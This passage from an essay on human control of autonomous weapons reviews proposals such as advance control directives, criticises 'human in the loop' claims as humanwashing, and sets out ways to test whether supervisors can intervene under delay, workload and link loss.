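In an earlier chapter with the same main title, *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) compares orders to a weapon with advance care directives, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. An "advance control directive" would record what an autonomous system may do while out of contact. It would cover, among other things, the terrain and weather in which the system works, the authorised missions, the commander's risk preferences and who is responsible for what.

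Commanders would prepare this method in simulations that slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until people can follow each decision. Its main advantage is that lawyers, engineers and commanders can argue about a hard case for a week, which no crew can do during an attack. When the link returns, the system sends a record of what it did.

When the scene changes, the system compares what it senses with the situations in the directive. This works for changes that the planners foresaw and the sensors can detect. In Devitt's example of how it could fail, software classifies cardboard wheels as an enemy truck with 95% confidence. The system would then find a match and go ahead with the attack.

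Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives are not linked to the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition can change quickly in ways that nobody planned for. She replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions that people can plan. This is convincing for her less controversial examples, such as a robot searching a tunnel for trapped miners or a torpedo sent to disable a ship, but much less so for a munition over a busy road.

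An article from the University of Southern Denmark raises a different objection to machine-enforced limits, which is that preventing a person from breaking the law isn't the same as enabling that person to comply with it. A commander who orders an attack and relies on the weapon to refuse anything unlawful may cause no violation, but hasn't made the judgement that the law requires.

The two approaches can be combined, with a crew supervising live while the link works and the weapon following a directive when the link fails. No directive can list every situation, so it needs a default for situations it doesn't cover. For most weapons, apart from missile defences, the safest default is not to attack.

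### A loop without a way back

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that calling a system "human in the loop" often makes it sound safe without explaining what the human does. They compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green they are. Their examples are mostly civil decision-support systems in fields such as healthcare and public administration.

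The paper distinguishes two meanings of "loop". A friend who keeps you "in the loop" gives you information without expecting you to act on it. In a control loop, a person's instruction travels back to the machine and changes what it does. Remotely operated robots have a control loop, but the decision systems the paper criticises don't.

The word "loop" fits an armed drone better than it fits most systems, until the drone's command link fails. If pictures still arrive but commands no longer get through, the supervisor is in the information loop but out of the control loop. An official could truthfully say that a person was watching throughout the attack, even though that person could no longer intervene.

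Wilson and colleagues ask what people can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. These questions can expose a bad design for handling a changed scene, though the paper doesn't propose a design of its own. It also cites a review of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That average is weak evidence about any particular weapon, but it means a manufacturer can't assume that adding a supervisor improves the result.

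### Measuring whether people can intervene

A useful test would stage problems that require a supervisor to intervene, such as a bystander approaching or the software following the wrong truck, and count how often the supervisor intervenes in time. The delay, the number of platforms and the interruptions should match those expected in use. Problems should also be rare, because people who know that something will go wrong every few minutes watch more carefully than a crew on a quiet shift.

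The success rate has to count problems that occur while the link is down. If testers stage 200 problems, 40 of them during interruptions, and supervisors stop 136 of the other 160 but none of those 40, the success rate is 85% with a working link but 68% overall. Testers also need to include harmless scenes, because otherwise a supervisor who aborts every attack would score 100% with a working link. Running the same tests without a supervisor would show whether supervision reduces mistaken attacks.

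As with the ten test launches of the TFL-1 module, a short run of successes is weak evidence that a supervisor is reliable. A supervisor who fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

For weapons that lose and regain permissions, Oktenli wants testers to plot those permissions over time during simulated jamming and deception. The plot would show whether permissions shrink at the declared point, return too early or swing back and forth. He notes that the Pentagon's test manual already calls for testing under electronic attack and degraded conditions, but doesn't make permissions over time a standard measurement.

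It is unclear whether any armed force has published a trial that measured successful interventions under delay, workload and link loss together. Experiments with civil robots have covered parts of this. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), 20 people each supervised a real four-legged robot for three ten-minute sessions, with no alerts, alerts at a fixed threshold or alerts chosen by a trained program. They also had to verify objects, which added workload, but the study did not include link loss. The researchers had first run the robot without help to learn where it got into trouble, and a weapon test should do the same.

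*Toward RAPS* (2024) delayed messages between players and a distant robot by 0, 5 or 10 s, but the task was a resource-management game. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) measured how fast people reacted to changes in the situation and how well they did a second task at the same time, and both measurements would suit a weapon test.

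Experience may change what supervisors notice. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices waited for obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped moving, while experts gave the robot more time and stepped in when they saw it working inefficiently. A munition heading for the wrong truck doesn't stop, so a novice wouldn't see the usual sign, and an expert who waits could use up the few seconds left to abort.
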